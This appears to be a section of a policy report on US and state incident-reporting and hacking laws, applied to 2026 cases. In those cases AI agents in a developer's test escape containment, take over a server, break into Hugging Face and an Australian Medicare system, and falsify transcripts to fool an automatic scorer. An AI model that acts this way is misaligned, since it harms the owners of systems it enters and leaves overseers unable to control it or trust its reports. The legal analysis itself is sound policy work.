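Vulnerability disclosure works mostly by custom. OpenAI told JFrog about the Artifactory flaw in July because responsible finders do so, and no general US law would have punished it for keeping quiet. In the European Union, however, the Cyber Resilience Act gives a product's maker 24 hours to warn the authorities once it learns that attackers are using a flaw. The act's reporting duties were due to begin in September 2026.

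Federal contractors will have a deadline too. Upcoming rules will give them 72 hours to report a breach, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, October 2026). The rules cover "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a reporting law for AI developers. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that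 deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, borrows much of this approach but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

### CIRCIA and its missing rule

Under CIRCIA, an organization would have 72 hours to tell CISA about a serious incident, counting from when it reasonably believes one has occurred. It would have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. If a hospital concluded at 9 a.m. on Monday that criminals had locked its records, and paid them at noon on Tuesday, it would have to report the payment by noon on Wednesday and the incident by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

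Before the act, the government relied on victims to volunteer information. Congress abandoned that approach after two large attacks, as SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian spies hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network software. In the other, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line.

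In CIRCIA, Congress left CISA to decide by final rule which organizations must report, which incidents are serious enough to report, and when the requirement takes effect. Until the requirement takes effect, a hospital that doesn't report an incident to CISA is not violating CIRCIA.

CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations. An organization in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors would have to report if it was too big to count as a small business in its industry or met a test for its sector. For example, a water system would have to report if it served more than 3,300 people. The final version may well cover fewer organizations, since many commenters asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork.

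The smallest operators, including many of the organizations Leiserson worries about most, will probably fall below the cutoff wherever it is set. They could still benefit, because a large hospital's report could become a warning to a rural clinic the next day. But an attacker who targeted only small clinics might not show up in the compulsory reports at all.

CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, and then a target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, which gave companies another chance to lobby, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The rule was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino, and on December 2 Leiserson described the law as not yet implemented. Such reviews normally last up to 90 days, so this one should end by December 30 unless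 the White House extends it. Major rules usually take effect 60 days after publication, so compulsory reporting is unlikely to begin before February 2027.

Leiserson's "soda straw" warning, which White quoted, fairly describes the table above. Bank supervisors hear about banks, state officials about leaked personal data, and the SEC about what matters to shareholders. CISA's job is to connect these incidents, but it has no right to most of the reports.

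Meanwhile, CISA has tried to get more information from the reports it does receive. On November 9 it introduced a new form on which people indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider. The form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods, to describe what an intruder did. This should help analysts notice when the same intruder has attacked two victims. But the categories Mascellino lists don't distinguish an AI agent from a human attacker, and many victims couldn't tell the difference anyway.

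### The deadlines applied to three cases

The table below applies the deadlines to the Hugging Face, Medicare and Treasury dates. The CIRCIA entries show how CISA's 2024 proposal would have applied if it had been in force.

| Possible report | Clock starts (2026) | Rule | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face on its intruder | By July 13 | CIRCIA, if it covered Hugging Face | July 16 | Hugging Face told the public on July 16 and said it had reported to law enforcement |
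| OpenAI on its hacked Artifactory server | July 4–6 | CIRCIA, doubtful | July 7–9 | OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw |
| OpenAI on the attack on Hugging Face | July 20 | California's AI law, doubtful | August 4 | OpenAI told the public on July 21 |
| OpenAI on the Medicare breach | By August 12 | California's AI law, very doubtful | August 27 | OpenAI told Services Australia on September 10 |
| FinCEN to CISA | Unknown, by November 24 | Federal guidelines | One hour later | CISA was investigating by November 25 |
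| FinCEN to Congress | When FinCEN had reason to think the breach major | Federal law | Seven days later | No date made public |

Without a legal deadline, Hugging Face gave notice about as quickly as CIRCIA would have required. Whether it had any other duty to notify depends on what was in the files the agents copied. State breach laws and European privacy law could have required notices if the files contained personal data, but not if they contained only source code.

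CIRCIA requires a report from the organization that experiences an incident, so OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents did to Hugging Face, though it might have had to report what they did to its own server. From that report, CISA would have known by July 9 at the latest, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face, that something had taken over a machine at a leading AI developer. The report probably would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's own leaders didn't yet understand what the agents were doing. OpenAI's lawyers could also have argued that the misuse of a test server by the company's own software was not a serious incident.

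The best argument that California's AI law required OpenAI to report would be that the agents deceived the company. They falsified some of their transcripts, but apparently to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead its staff. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state keeps these reports confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one anyway. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries, without names.

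The Medicare breach falls outside every rule considered here. The victim was a foreign government agency, so CIRCIA would not have covered it. Australian privacy law requires an agency to notify people when a leak of their personal information is likely to cause serious harm, but OpenAI found no evidence that the AI agent had reached any personal information. OpenAI was the only party that knew of the breach, and it had no clear legal duty to tell anyone. If a 72-hour rule had applied to operators of AI agents, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by August 15, 26 days before its email.

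FinCEN had the clearest duties because it is a federal agency. CIRCIA would add little, since the proposed rule exempts agencies that already report to CISA. None of these deadlines applies to notifying the banks.

Notifying victims would be especially awkward for FinCEN if investigators found that suspicious activity reports had leaked. Agencies normally tell people when a breach has exposed their data. But the ban on tipping off customers applies to officials as well as banks, and a breach notice would reveal to suspected money launderers that they had been reported.

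The November outages mostly aren't covered by the rules either, because CIRCIA applies to incidents in which someone or something acts without lawful authority, which excludes a misconfigured router in Arkansas. Banks are an exception because their 36-hour rule can cover a failed upgrade that cuts off large numbers of customers, even without an attacker. JPMorgan Chase may therefore have had to tell its supervisor about its November problems, depending on how many people couldn't reach their accounts.

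### Why hacking law fits AI agents badly

At the December hearing, Burlison pointed to existing laws against fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers. He and Chilson wanted the government to use the laws it has before adding new ones, though Burlison also called for stronger federal privacy protections.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the obvious candidate. In September, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told senators that any long account of the OpenAI hack would "read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

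But that substitution changes the most important fact, which is what a person knew at the time. Under Justice Department policy, which Johnson quoted in October, prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. An employee who typed the commands would have known those facts, but no human at OpenAI knew in July that anything was entering Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department unit that handles cybersecurity, told Johnson he would not be looking at a CFAA charge for these hacks under current law.

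The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) disagrees and relies on two older cases. In 1988 a program that Robert Morris wrote copied itself across the early internet and disabled computers at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although the program had spread without further instructions from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a claim go forward against the carmaker, whose remote software update had caused unintended damage.

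Neither case fits OpenAI's very well. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars, though neither intended the damage. OpenAI didn't intend the access and had made a poor attempt to prevent it.

A ruling in August left the same gap. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected that order. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that, on the court's reading, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA. The hard part is working out which person. With a shopping agent, the customer who sent it to Amazon is a sensible candidate, but nobody sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

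Prosecutors may find it easier to show knowledge next time. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it didn't know its model might do this. The argument is fairly strong against OpenAI in particular, because it restarted its tests in July, days after learning that agents had taken over a server. But knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is closer to recklessness than to intent. The legal news site Above the Law doubts that the test was even criminally reckless. It compares removing a model's safeguards to disabling a car's brakes for a crash test, and notes that OpenAI meant to keep the model contained.

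In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, likened the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison is a good one for a civil suit, because courts have long made the keepers of dangerous animals pay for damage whatever they intended, but it doesn't help a prosecutor who has to prove intent.

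In June, President Trump signed an order that, according to Above the Law, prioritizes CFAA cases against people "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". That description fits a criminal who uses an agent much better than a developer who has lost control of one, and a president can't remove the law's intent requirement by order. Senator Hawley wants Congress to remove it by making developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. Bailey's reservation is that laws like the CFAA are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

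Making every escape a crime could also discourage reporting. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old records. An engineer who thought such a search might send a colleague to prison would have a reason not to start one. Congress addressed a similar problem in CIRCIA, which generally stops regulators from punishing a company using information they learned only from its report.

### The FTC and the SAFE AI Act

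Chilson prefers Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and doesn't require the FTC to prove intent. A company can act unfairly through carelessness. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A developer that gives hundreds of agents a shared login and a path to the internet seems careless enough to be acting unfairly.

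Injury would be harder to show, because the agents copied private files from Hugging Face but apparently did little lasting damage, and the best-known victims were organizations, not consumers. Section 5 also generally doesn't allow a fine for a first violation, so the FTC more often obtains an order requiring the company to change its practices, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. Chilson's proposal that the FTC define a duty to reduce grave risks would clarify the standard. But neither Section 5 nor the CFAA requires a developer to report a hack by its own agent.

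The Medicare breach is a good answer to Burlison on reporting, because existing law might let someone punish OpenAI once the facts were out but didn't require OpenAI to reveal them. Plummer's proposal that developers report serious incidents to federal regulators would fill that gap, provided that "serious" covered a break-in with little damage. His separate proposal for compulsory testing before release could lead to more escapes unless sandboxes improve, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

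White reports that the safety commitments Trump and the major AI developers agreed to already include the independent evaluations Plummer wants, but those commitments aren't binding. The bipartisan October letter from Senators Cantwell and Rounds went further and called for mandatory federal safety standards, according to Johnson.

In November, House Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of a similar proposal, the SAFE AI Act. Johnson reports that it would require AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and to disclose how they use AI to do research and development autonomously. Companies would face civil penalties for violations. They would also have to set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers on safety and security.

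The outline would help with one weakness of Chilson's approach, because regulators could hold a company to the promises in its published framework. If OpenAI had published a rule that staff must stop a test when an agent escapes, letting the run continue in June would have clearly violated it. But the outline, as Johnson summarizes it, sets no deadline for telling a victim or the government about an incident. The sponsors could add one when they write the bill, which they will probably have to introduce in the new Congress in January.

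Burlison's concern about slow rules deserves some weight. CIRCIA passed in 2022 and still isn't working, largely because Congress left the hardest definitions to an agency. A reporting law for AI developers could easily take as long, which is an argument for a short law that sets the deadline itself.

### The cost of telling people early

Short deadlines require victims to report while they are still working out what happened. In remarks published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), a witness complained that the rules punish victims by demanding information in the first 48 to 72 hours, when an intrusion is changing fastest. Two cases from 2026 support this complaint. Hugging Face's first public account didn't mention the possibility of a developer's test, and the explanation for the FAA's ground stop was still changing after two weeks.

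An early mistake does much less harm in a private report than in a public one. An analyst at CISA can treat the first account as provisional, and CIRCIA requires victims to send updates as they learn more. Investors may sell shares because of the first public account and can't undo the sale when a correction arrives. This is a good reason to set the deadline for telling the government before the deadline for telling the public.

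Early disclosure can also help attackers. A public notice can expose flaws that have no patch, and it may warn an intruder who still has a hidden way back in. The SEC's rule lets a company delay its filing if the attorney general finds that publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Private reports carry a smaller risk, but spies would want a collection of them, and federal agencies have had trouble keeping intruders out. CISA should probably collect only what it needs in the first 72 hours.

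These reasons for secrecy are weak when the intruder is a runaway agent. OpenAI's agent had finished its Medicare task in June, so news reports in August would not have alerted it. The flaw was still open, which was a reason to tell Services Australia privately and at once.

Companies complain most about duplicate reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a GAO panel that heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies. A publicly traded bank that found a serious intruder on a Monday morning could have to report to its supervisor by Tuesday night and, under CIRCIA, to CISA by Thursday. It might also have to tell its investors by Friday. The few engineers trying to remove the intruder would also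 have to supply the facts for all three reports.

CIRCIA partly solves this by letting a company skip the report to CISA if it already gives another federal agency much the same information on a similar schedule and that agency has agreed to pass it on. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies can't judge how well the rule fits until they see the final text.

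Compulsory reports will also miss attacks that fail. A bank that blocks an unfamiliar agent has suffered no serious incident, but other banks would want to know about the attempt. Companies share such warnings through a voluntary program that Congress created in 2015, which protects them from some lawsuits. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that infrastructure associations want lawmakers to renew the program for another ten years and say AI threats make renewal urgent.

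Developers whose agents break into other people's systems rarely have to report it, so duplicate reporting is not yet a burden for them. Requiring them to send the system's owner a short notice would add little work.
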